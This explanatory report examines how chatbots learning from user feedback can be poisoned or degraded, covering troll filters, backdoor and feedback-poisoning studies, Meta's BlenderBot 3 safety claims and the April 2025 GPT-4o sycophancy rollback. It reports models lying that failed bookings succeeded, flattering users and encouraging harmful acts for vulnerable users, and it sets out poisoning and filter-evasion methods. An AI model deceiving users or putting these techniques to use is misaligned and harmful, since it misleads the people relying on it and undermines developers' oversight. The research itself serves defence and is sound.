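| Gaslight trolls | Send only hard, unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter works well against ordinary trolls. In that experiment, where four labels in ten are false, it reduces the error from 31% to 12%, not far above the 8% that perfect removal would give. Discarding whole users and doing nothing else gave 23%, which is worse than judging message by message. The combined filter caught 83% of the messages it should have removed, but only 54% of the messages it removed were ones that should have gone. When all the users are honest, these mistaken removals raise the error by one percentage point.

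### A score that remembers

Ju and colleagues also designed a softer filter, which lets a person's record count for or against each message without condemning the person outright. It gives each message *x* a score:

score(*x*) = α · *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) · *g*(the same user's other messages)

Here *f* measures how far the cross-check model agrees with the user's label. If the label is "unsafe", *f* is the probability *p* that the model gives to "unsafe". If the label is "safe", *f* is 1 − *p*. The second term, *g*, is the average of *f* over everything else the user has labelled. The developer chooses α, which sets the message's weight relative to the user's record, and a threshold below which messages are dropped.

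Suppose that α and the threshold are both 0.5. Ana marks a sarcastic message as safe. The model gives a 0.6 chance that it is unsafe, so *f* is 0.4, and a filter based on the message alone would drop it. But Ana's other labels average 0.9, so her score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and the message stays. Ben gives the same message the same label, but his other labels average 0.2, so he scores 0.30 and the filter drops it. Ben then marks a plainly friendly message as safe. This time *f* is 0.9 and he scores 0.55, so the filter keeps the only honest label he supplied.

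At α = 1 the formula gives the user's record no weight, so each message is judged on its own. (Ju and colleagues write that this happens at α = 0, which does not fit their formula.) In SafetyMix the soft filter left an error of 15% with ordinary trolls, somewhat worse than the combined filter, but it did not hurt performance when everyone was honest.

The researchers also tried it on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, each of which three paid workers had judged. Using the whole record again identified poor messages better than looking at each message alone. They did not retrain the chatbot on the messages that remained after filtering, so the result only concerns detection. Even in SafetyMix, the system being trained is a classifier with two possible answers. A chatbot that learns from whole sentences can pick up bad lessons in many more ways, and Ju and colleagues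 expect trolls to exploit different kinds of feedback differently.

### Who gets past the filter

Gaslight trolls send difficult unsafe messages and label every one of them safe. Against these trolls, none of the methods improved on the 21% error seen with no filter. The combined filter raised the error to 28%, and discarding whole users raised it to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect this is partly because nobody else in the data labels messages of that kind correctly, which leaves the cross-check model no way to learn better. This is uncomfortable because it resembles real use. Most people who chat with a demo label nothing, so a developer that learns from their messages is in effect treating every message as safe.

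A patient attacker could get past the scoring rule. Suppose Cora labels honestly for months and earns an average of 0.95, then marks a vile message as safe. The model gives that label an *f* of only 0.1, but her score is still 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, so the message stays in the training data. The combined filter removes individual disagreements even from users in good standing, so it would have dropped this message, along with Ana's sarcastic one.

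An attacker with many accounts poses the opposite problem. A new account has no other messages for *g* to average. The developer can refuse to learn from accounts without a record, but this shuts out honest newcomers and delays the attacker only until the accounts build up good records. SafetyMix gives each troll a single account, so its results don't cover this case.

The cross-check can also backfire if there are too many trolls. If trolls flip 80% of their labels and make up more than 62.5% of users, most labels in the data are false. The model may then start to match the trolls' labels, so that the cross-check flags the helpers instead. Even half would be a very high share of trolls in an ordinary week, but a coordinated crowd could exceed that for an evening, as Tay's attackers perhaps did.

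Some honest people will look suspicious from the start. Suppose that Dee's dialect uses a word affectionately that the model treats as an insult. She correctly marks her messages as safe, but the model classifies them as unsafe, and because she uses the word often, her whole record looks bad. With an *f* of 0.4 and an average of 0.45, she scores 0.425 and the filter discards her. SafetyMix contains nobody like her, because its helpers always agree with the reference labels. The combined filter's loss of one percentage point is an average, and in a real product much of that loss could fall on a few groups of users. The model may also have the most to learn from these users, since a label that matches its existing prediction teaches it little.

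All the user-based filters need a record to work with, which makes them much easier to use with batch updating. A developer that collects conversations for three months can look at everything a person did before training on any of it. With online updating, the model has already learned from a troll's first message when the second arrives. The developer could hold back each person's messages until there are enough to judge, but by then it has reinvented the batch. Confining updates to the user they came from would protect everyone else from Ben and Cora, at the price of giving up whatever Ana could have taught the shared model. (It would not stop an attacker from planting text in someone else's stored memory, which is a separate weakness.)

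Ju and colleagues did not study whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds of learning. Errors could build up because any that slip through one round help train the model that does the cross-check in the next. Ju and colleagues also mention an alternative they did not test, in which trusted users police the others, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism.

### A few hundred documents

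Research in 2025 undermined the argument that a large training set protects against malicious contributors. Developers have often found this argument reassuring because one person's share of a training set with a million contributors is tiny, and it shrinks as the set grows.

Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, meant to install a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a particular trigger phrase is present. Here the phrase was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The larger models were also trained on more clean text, with the largest getting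 over 20 times as much as the smallest, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of their training text.

Whether the backdoor worked depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. With 250 documents it worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not work. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

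The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main round and more closely resembles updating a chatbot in batches. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but mixed in examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard tests, so a developer running those tests would have seen nothing wrong.

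This finding may not apply directly to chatbots that learn from users. Souly and colleagues assume that an attacker can write training examples freely, but a user writes only one side of a conversation, and the developer may train on neither side. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and they do not know whether subtler behaviours need more examples. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the main round of training survive the kind of safety training commercial models get, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive.

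Even so, the result means that the share of bad data a filter removes is the wrong measure of how well it protects against a determined attacker. The developer needs to know how many bad examples are left and whether they all train the model toward the same behavior. The combined filter caught 83% of bad examples from ordinary trolls, which is useful if the aim is a classifier with a tolerable error rate. But if 250 examples are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker who gets 1,500 into the data would still have 255 left after a filter removed 83% of them. These figures come from different experiments, so this is only an illustration.

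### Teaching a falsehood with a thumbs-up

A user of a commercial chatbot normally cannot write its training data, but she can ask questions and press a button to approve the answers. This seems to give her very little power, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) measures how much. Its imagined attacker is a user with no special access. She words her questions so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, and she approves the statement when it does. The developer later trains a shared model on all users' ratings, including hers.

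The MIT and IBM researchers simulated the ratings and trained open models with seven billion parameters. In the basic experiment, a tenth of the 2,000 rated answers came from the attacker. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

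Diluting the malicious ratings helped little here too. When 100 of them were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker's ratings all push the model in the same direction, while other people's ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. The model's scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

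These are forced choices, however, and people seldom ask a chatbot questions that way. When the researchers simply asked what the animal was, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. They needed 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, to get the false story into 16% of its answers, and no developer should train on data that bad. The effect was also much smaller with a second common training method, at about 11% in forced choices and 5% in open answers, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. The experiments also leave out any private safeguards commercial developers may have.

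The exception was computer code. The attacker favoured programs that skip a routine security check when they connect to a website. The original 200 malicious ratings were enough to make the trained model omit this check from 60% of the programs it wrote in answer to open questions. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit that a model already has than to teach it a new claim. If so, the most effective attacks on a shared model will be those that make its existing careless habits slightly more common.

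SafetyMix's filters would probably miss most of this. They look for disagreement about whether a message is offensive, and a false share-price report or an insecure line of code isn't offensive. A model with no information about the animal also has no good basis for rejecting a positive rating of an answer about it. The developer could limit how many ratings it accepts from one account, which would help at least until the attacker opened more accounts. It could also ignore ratings of answers that the user had largely dictated.

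A surer defence is to check what users are teaching the chatbot. A program can scan code for the missing security step, and a clerk can look up what the stock market did. For a great many subjects, no such check exists. Where one does, the developer has to pay for it, though free feedback from the public was meant to save the developer that expense.

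## Did the evidence support Meta's claim that BlenderBot 3 would grow safer with use?

When Meta claimed in August 2022 that BlenderBot 3 got safer as people used it, the company had not yet trained the chatbot on anything the public had said to it. It did so over the following months and published the results in June 2023 as BlenderBot 3x. The results show fairly clearly that training on public conversations can improve a chatbot's answers. The evidence that it makes them safer is weaker, and much of the gain in safety came from things Meta's researchers added themselves.

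### The announcement and the technical report

In the announcement, Shuster and colleagues said initial experiments showed that the more people interact with the model, "the better and safer it becomes over time", though they added that safety was still an open problem. Anyone who read this while using the demo would have taken the claim of improvement to describe the chatbot they were using.

The technical report released with the announcement does not support the claim that BlenderBot 3 was already growing safer with use. The model on the website was static, and most of the learning experiments had used paid crowdworkers. It was reasonable to predict that public feedback would make the demo safer, but Meta described the improvement in the present tense.

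The announcement also presented an algorithm called Director as part of Meta's approach, but according to the technical report, the released version of BlenderBot 3 did not yet use it. BlenderBot 3x later used a different method. An ordinary language model picks each word according to how likely it is to come next. Director also estimates whether the word belongs in the kind of reply that people have marked as good, and a word has to do well on both scores. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and second scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the model will favour the second word, although it was less likely to come next. In Meta's tests, Director did better than several alternatives.

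Meta's claim about trolls has a similar gap. In a shorter version of the announcement for Meta's newsroom, Shuster and colleagues described a chatbot designed to improve through helpful feedback "while avoiding learning from unhelpful or dangerous responses". Meta had experiments on filtering out trolls to support this. But filtering training data does not help people who are talking to a model that has stopped training, and on launch day there was nothing to filter.

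In the technical report, Meta also committed to not deploying a retrained model before studying how its safety compares with the old model's. The announcement says more vaguely that agents which keep learning "must be continually evaluated". The rule is a good one, and it makes sense only if retraining might make the chatbot less safe. The announcement's headline promised a chatbot that "improves its skills and safety over time", so its readers would not have guessed that Meta's researchers took that possibility seriously.

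### The safeguards at launch

Visitors first had to accept the adults-only terms. After that, most of their protection came from software around the model. A safety classifier checked each reply before the visitor saw it, and a list of offensive keywords provided a cruder check. If a reply failed, the system replaced it with a canned one, which usually offered to change the subject. The page showed when this had happened. Meta had also trained BlenderBot 3 to respond civilly when someone objected to what it had said.

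The classifier had learned from toxic comments on Wikipedia and from messages that paid workers wrote, sometimes while trying to trick a chatbot or an earlier classifier. It was therefore best prepared for the kinds of abuse that paid workers think of. Meta also acknowledged that a chatbot that changes the subject to avoid every sensitive topic will often seem evasive or dull.

Visitors could give each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could mark a disliked reply as off-topic, nonsensical, rude, spam or other. This feedback may help users of a later version, but it comes too late to protect the person who has just read the reply. The listed reasons also don't clearly cover some failures. A reader who got a courteous reply repeating an antisemitic conspiracy theory might reasonably choose "nonsensical" or "other", and Meta's count of rude or inappropriate replies would exclude it.

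### An automatic test of the model alone

Before release, Meta tested BlenderBot 3 with Safety Bench, a set of automatic tests that Dinan and colleagues had published with their release framework. It sends a chatbot prewritten messages, from harmless ones to ones meant to provoke a bad reply, and uses automatic detectors to count the unsafe replies.

The largest BlenderBot 3 did best among the models compared on every kind of message except adversarial unsafe ones. On those, the detectors flagged 27.8% of its replies, against 16.1% for the first BlenderBot, which Meta had released two years earlier. Shuster and colleagues wrote in the announcement that the model, before any safeguards, was level with similar models such as BlenderBot 2 and better than OPT-175B, the general language model they had built it from. That is a fair description of the results as a whole, but the adversarial result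 mattered because Meta was about to put the chatbot on a public website under its own name, where it could expect many adversarial messages.

The 27.8% figure shows how much Meta relied on the classifier. It doesn't estimate what the public experienced, because the classifier and keyword list would have caught some of those replies before a visitor saw them.

### Fifteen flagged messages

Meta relied on the feedback buttons to measure the public's experience. It announced that users had flagged 0.16% of the chatbot's responses as rude or inappropriate. According to the technical report, that percentage was out of 9,197 messages from the large model, so users flagged about 15 messages.

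Fifteen flags are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If each reply had the same independent chance of being flagged, the 95% interval for that count would run from about 8 to 25, which corresponds to a rate between 0.09% and 0.27% of replies. The true uncertainty is wider because flags are not independent. One visitor who repeatedly provokes the chatbot can produce several, and a few more such visitors would have been enough to double Meta's figure.

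The rate was also measured on unusually mild users. It appeared in the announcement, so it must come from before the general opening, presumably from a small trial that Meta had advertised to assess the system. ParlAI's researchers later compared that trial with what followed and found that, before the press coverage, users had far fewer adversarial conversations, triggered the safety classifier less, and talked much less about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive. Meta could not infer much about later users from a rate measured on these early ones.

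### The first weekend

Meta opened the demo on a Friday. By Monday, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) had reported antisemitic replies and apparent doubt about whether Joe Biden was president. BlenderBot 3 also told people that Donald Trump had not lost the 2020 election, and that it was a Christian and a plumber. Meyer noted that its opinion of Mark Zuckerberg ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative", depending on who was asking.

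Unlike Tay, BlenderBot 3 had not learned these things from users over the weekend, because its weights had not changed. A visitor could steer its replies within a conversation, and it could pick up nonsense from a web search, but otherwise the replies came from the same model that Meta had tested.

On the Monday, Meta's Joelle Pineau added a note to the announcement defending public demos as painful but necessary. She also gave new figures showing that users had flagged 0.11% of responses as inappropriate, based on "feedback provided by 25 percent of participants on 260K bot messages".

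Newspaper examples show that a failure is possible and how bad it can be, but not how common such failures are. The flag rate, about 286 replies in 260,000, measures how often replies were flagged but not how serious they were, because a brusque remark and a reply about rabbis and a "final solution" each count as one flag.

Meta had not retrained the model between the two measurements, so the fall from 0.16% to 0.11% can't be a sign that the chatbot was getting safer with use. The new rate is within the range of rates consistent with the first 15 flags, so the underlying rate may not have changed. If it did, the cause was a change in the visitors or in how they used the buttons.

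### What the silent users had seen

Sampling error is no longer much of a problem with 286 flags, but the denominator is, because Pineau's sentence leaves it unclear which 260,000 messages she meant.

The 260,000 replies can hardly all have been rated. In the data Meta later analysed, users reacted to only about 4.5% of replies, so 260,000 rated replies would imply nearly six million replies in a few days. The 260,000 could be every reply in some set of conversations, including those with participants who never used the buttons. In that case the 0.11% counts three-quarters of the participants as having nothing to report. If they received three-quarters of the replies, the rate among people who used the buttons was about 0.44%. The 260,000 could also be the replies that the active quarter received. This fits the arithmetic best, since conversations later averaged about twelve replies each.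 At that rate, the 70,000 conversations Meta had collected by then would contain some 850,000 replies, and a quarter of those is about 210,000. But the 0.11% would still count unrated replies as having no problem, and even active users left most replies unrated.

Either way, the figure counts every unflagged reply as acceptable. But people may also leave a bad reply unflagged because they are bored, have already closed the page, or were trying to provoke it.

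Meta deserves credit for checking this claim. ParlAI's researchers took the conversations that users had agreed to share between 5 August and 17 November 2022, with about 2.8 million chatbot replies, and paid workers to judge a sample of messages, with three workers judging each one. They also split the conversations into standard and adversarial, counting a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they call relatively arbitrary.

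| Replies from BlenderBot 3 | All conversations | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users flagged as inappropriate | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Paid workers judged inappropriate | 1.1% | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The paid workers found eleven times as many inappropriate replies as users had flagged. The rate the workers found was four times as high in hostile conversations as in friendly ones, while the rate of user flags hardly changed. From user flags alone, Meta would have concluded that BlenderBot 3 behaved equally well in both. A plausible reason the flag rate hardly changed is that people who goad a chatbot into saying something vile don't then report it.

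If 1.1% of all replies were inappropriate, as the workers' ratings suggest, the whole dataset contains about 30,000 inappropriate replies. Users flagged fewer than 3,000 replies as inappropriate, and paid workers rated 46% of the flagged replies they reviewed as good. Users therefore probably flagged no more than one in twenty inappropriate replies. The lack of a complaint was also an unreliable sign of general quality. Workers rated 82.5% of the replies that users hadn't rated as good, which implies roughly 460,000 poor replies that nobody complained about, compared with about 56,000 that received a thumbs-down.

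Paid workers gave a much better estimate of the rate of bad replies than the buttons did, because they looked at every message they were given. They can still misjudge replies, since they read other people's conversations without knowing the intended tone or any private jokes, and they often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable.

### What Meta did with the conversations

BlenderBot 3x was the first real test of Meta's forecast. Its training data came from about 227,000 conversations held during the same three and a half months of the demo. Meta eventually released a larger set of over 353,000 conversations. According to ParlAI, about 30% of participants had been adversarial or toxic.

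The researchers first needed a way to label millions of replies as good or bad. They trained a reward model, a classifier that predicts how a person would judge a message, and compared several sources of ratings to train it on. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the public was right 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users who disagreed with the model too often, one of the methods against trolls, raised this to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 ratings from paid workers gave 88.8% accuracy, and using both sources together gave 89.2%.

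In another comparison on validation data, fewer than 2,000 paid ratings did better than all of the public's feedback. Adding the public's clicks to all the paid ratings available for training improved accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. On a separate test of distinguishing safe messages from unsafe ones, adding the filtered clicks to the paid ratings lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%. The researchers raised it above 98% by adding older safety datasets, which other paid workers had largely produced.

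The public still supplied the conversations, which Meta could not easily have bought. Paid workers rated real exchanges, with subjects and provocations that visitors had chosen. But the announcement had described a chatbot that improved through its users' feedback, and most of the useful judgement about what was good or bad came from people Meta paid.

The researchers used the labels to train the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. For the bad replies they used a method called Cringe loss. At each token in a bad reply, it picks another token to which the model had assigned a high probability and adjusts the weights to favour that alternative. Simply training a small version of the model to imitate everything visitors had typed lowered its quality score by about four percentage points, which is unsurprising because some of those messages were bad.

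### Better answers without safer ones

The researchers tested their methods on a version of BlenderBot 3 with three billion parameters. They measured quality by the share of its replies that the reward model approved, and safety by the share that a safety classifier passed. They tested safety on conversations at four levels, from no violations to many. The table gives the lowest and highest levels.

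| Training of the small model | Quality | Safe replies, friendly conversations | Safe replies, most adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on good and bad replies | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus one canned reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus varied canned replies, discouraged in safe conversations | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

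The second row comes closest to what Meta promised in 2022, and there the chatbot got better but no safer. In the most adversarial conversations, 40% of its replies were unsafe, up from 36%. That difference may be chance, but there is no sign of a gain in safety, even though the reward model was trained partly on safety data. ParlAI's researchers suggest two causes. The reward model scored many qualities besides safety, and it may have approved some unsafe replies, which training would have reinforced.

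They then replaced each unsafe chatbot reply in the public conversations with a canned one and trained the model on the result. This made the model almost perfectly safe, but it was almost useless because it learned to call every subject sensitive. Varying the wording of the canned replies and mentioning the topic in them helped a good deal. Adding examples that taught the model not to use these replies in harmless conversations brought the quality score back to 90.4%.

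The fix depended on the public, since visitors had found where the chatbot failed. But people then had to decide that safety needed separate treatment, write the replies, notice that the model was overusing them and correct for that. Learning from ratings alone would have produced only the results in the second row.

The near-perfect scores may overstate the model's safety, because the same updated classifier picked out the unsafe replies for training and then scored the results. If the classifier missed some kinds of unsafe reply, the trained model could still produce them and score well.

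### The full-size model

Meta then trained the 175-billion-parameter model in three rounds. It used the reward model and the updated safety classifier to label replies, and dropped the approved replies from conversations with users who had produced unsafe examples. Meta does not list the canned replies among the steps for this version. Paid workers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. They judged 0.4% inappropriate, down from 1.3%.

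This is the best evidence that BlenderBot 3 grew safer, but it has limits. The workers judged replies in 213 conversations, which the researchers had chosen from those whose earlier messages seemed safe. The comparison therefore shows that the new model was less likely to offend someone who was behaving well, but it didn't cover hostile conversations, where the original had been four times as likely to offend. The first round of training also improved the answers overall but left the inappropriate rate unchanged at 1.3%, and the rate fell only after the second round.

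ParlAI claims that BlenderBot 3x gives safer responses "in challenging situations". For the full-size model, the only published comparison that could have included such situations is a trial in the public demo, where users flagged 0.15% of the old model's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new one's. The trial had only 957 conversations. If each had the usual dozen replies and Meta split them evenly between the models, users flagged about nine replies from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The feedback buttons had also already proved a poor guide to what the chatbot was saying. The stronger results for hostile conversations come from tests that used the small model and an automatic judge.

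The public trial, however, understates how much the whole system had improved since August 2022, because the updated safety classifier checked both models' replies. On unsafe messages from the demo, the old classifier scored 51 out of 100 and the new one 98 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed messages and false alarms. This comparison was somewhat unfair to the old classifier, because any unsafe reply that reached a visitor was one it had missed. Even so, a classifier trained on real abuse should catch more of it.

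The new classifier also did worse on an older set of messages that paid workers had written specifically to fool classifiers. Its score fell by more than seven points, from 86 to 79. The researchers describe its performance on the older datasets as similar or unaffected, but that is true only of the other three. Meta's rule about relative safety should reveal this kind of loss, which happened while the headline score nearly doubled.

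Meta appears to have followed that rule, at least in the order of its work, since paid workers compared the versions before the public used the best one. But the published results for BlenderBot 3x do not include the adversarial part of Safety Bench, on which BlenderBot 3 had done worse than its predecessor. Repeating that test would have taken little effort and shown directly whether the known weakness had shrunk.

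None of these experiments tested whether the chatbot gets safer as more people use it. To test that, Meta would have had to compare versions trained on different numbers of conversations, say 50,000 and 200,000. The three rounds of training drew on the same set of public conversations, with new replies from the model in the later rounds. The results show the benefit of more training, which doesn't necessarily require more users.

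The researchers also made offensive replies rarer without using the public conversations. They trained two sizes of Llama, a newer Meta language model, on the original BlenderBot 3 material alone. Paid workers judged 0.6% and 0.9% of the replies inappropriate, compared with 1.3% for the original, though the Llama models gave noticeably worse answers. BlenderBot 3x still had the lowest rate, but part of the safety that Meta attributed to learning from the public might have come from starting with a different model.

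### What remained, and what became of the demo

Most of BlenderBot 3x's remaining mistakes were nonsensical or irrelevant replies. Members of the public flagged it as nonsensical or repetitive slightly more often than the old version, although the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. The researchers conceded that problems remained, including inappropriate replies to hostile users.

The researchers also came to think that the chatbot's safety depended partly on its surroundings. In LIGHT, the fantasy game where they had earlier collected conversations, players were given a character and scored on how well they acted it, and most of them behaved. BlenderBot's visitors just had a chat window with Meta's name on it. In a separate study, the group found that giving the chatbot a friendly cartoon face helped keep conversations friendly. If so, a developer can lower the rate of offensive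 replies without changing the model, and can raise it again by redesigning the page or attracting different users. A drop in the flag rate between two versions may therefore come from changes to the page or its users.

Meta seems never to have announced the end of the demo. The project page where Shuster and colleagues had promised to share conversations and model snapshots still offered a live demo in September 2025, but the page may simply have been out of date. BlenderBot 3 was meant to learn continually, but its only documented update from public conversations is BlenderBot 3x, which Meta published ten months after the launch. BlenderBot 3x was still the latest version on ParlAI's list of projects in July 2026.

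## Can feedback from well-meaning users make a chatbot less safe?

Feedback from well-meaning users can make a chatbot less safe, and it probably did so with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI had trained an update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered people and encouraged their worse impulses. Nothing suggests that trolls contributed, and filters like those Ju and colleagues tested would not have helped much, because it is normal for users to enjoy praise.

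### How a click changes the weights

A thumbs-up shows the developer that one person liked one reply. To train on it, the developer usually needs a way to score replies that nobody has rated yet. One common way is to train a reward model on the clicks, as Meta did for BlenderBot 3x. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage. The chatbot writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores each one using reward signals, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

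Suppose users ask a chatbot about their plans to quit their jobs and open a café on four months' savings. The chatbot can either warn them candidly that the money will run out before the café makes a profit, or flatter them by praising their courage. Among users who rate the reply they get, 60% approve of the candid one and 75% approve of the flattering one. At first the chatbot gives the flattering reply 20% of the time. A crude version of training would multiply each reply's probability by its approval rate, then rescale the results to add up to one. After one round, the flattering reply's share is 0.20 × 0.75 / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.60), or 24%. After ten rounds it is 70%, and after twenty it is 96%.

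Over those twenty rounds, overall approval rises from 63% to 74%, so a developer watching that number would think the chatbot was improving. Most users were happy with the candid reply too. It lost because training compares replies with each other, so even a modest difference in approval determines which reply wins if training continues long enough. Users give their feedback before they have opened the café, so training doesn't take into account whether it survives.

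*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why honest ratings can be misleading. People like to hear their own opinions confirmed. They rate a reply at once, though its bad effects may take months to appear. They also can't see everything the chatbot did, so they may give it a good rating for a job it has not done. Paid raters have some of these weaknesses too, but a model generally has no information about the rater who will judge it, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. Developers want users' ratings anyway, because they are free and because satisfied users are good for business.

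### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, is longer and explains how OpenAI trains and tests its updates. Willison (2025), an outside software developer, called the first "relatively thin" on his blog and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a system fails.

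GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT since May 2024, all of them batch updates to a shared model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

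Several changes can each pass when tested alone but fail when combined. In the café example, suppose the primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal scores them 0.60 and 0.75. If approval carries a share *w* of the total weight, the candid reply leads by 0.2 − 0.35*w*. If three changes each shift a fifth of the total weight to approval, any one of them leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.13, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01, and training then favours flattery.

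OpenAI's tests did not catch this. The model generally did well on automatic tests with fixed sets of questions. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not measure whether the chatbot was too agreeable to ordinary ones. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users to compare it with the old version (an A/B test), and they seemed to like it. Some in-house experts who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy.

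The A/B test was very unlikely to find the fault because it measured clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and an update trained partly to win clicks should do well on a count of clicks. OpenAI took the good result as evidence of the model's quality, but it mainly confirmed that the training had worked. The experts' unease was independent evidence, and OpenAI overrode it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

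The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

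It is uncertain how much of the fault came from the clicks. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory had made it worse in some cases, but neither account compares the update with a version that lacked the new signal.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests, sometimes try updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Anyone can check the last of these promises by reading the release notes. The promise about blocking matters more, because it stops users' approval from overriding all other evidence, but it is much harder to check from outside, because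 the public can't see when OpenAI holds back an update that a tester disliked.

The company also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better target because it might reflect what happened to the café. But a developer that measures satisfaction after six months can't use the result to judge an update it wants to release next week.

### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues had run a harsher version of the same process in 2024 with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then used the updated model in the next round.

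In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users treat the chatbot as a therapist and want its approval for a temptation, such as drugs or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them, and even advised them on how to go ahead. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all the settings.

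Not everyone who wants therapy rewards bad advice, so the researchers varied the share of users who did. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognise those users from background details and gave bad advice only to them, while the other 98% got sensible advice. This happened even when the model wasn't told that the vulnerable users were gullible.

An average hides this kind of targeting. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to all of the 2% and to nobody else, 98% of its replies will pass inspection. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 would have been ten million people, though Williams and colleagues chose that percentage for the experiment and did not estimate how many real users are so vulnerable. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same on them as the original.

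The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from safety training into each round, up to 75% of the data. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of travelling, which users are less likely to notice than a missing ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

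All the users in the experiment were simulated. In one setting, those who went ahead with something harmful always had a good experience, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. They saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are small and old by 2026 standards. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can lead a model to target particular users in ways that ordinary tests miss, but we can learn little from it about how common this is in products. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse if each user has a separate adapter, since each adapter would then be trained on one person's ratings.

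### Good ratings as a bad example

Ratings can mislead a model even if nobody trains it on them. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let agents consult a record of earlier jobs, including the feedback on each, before starting the next. In a 100-round customer-service simulation, they tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score collapsed at round 60, although a developer testing it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

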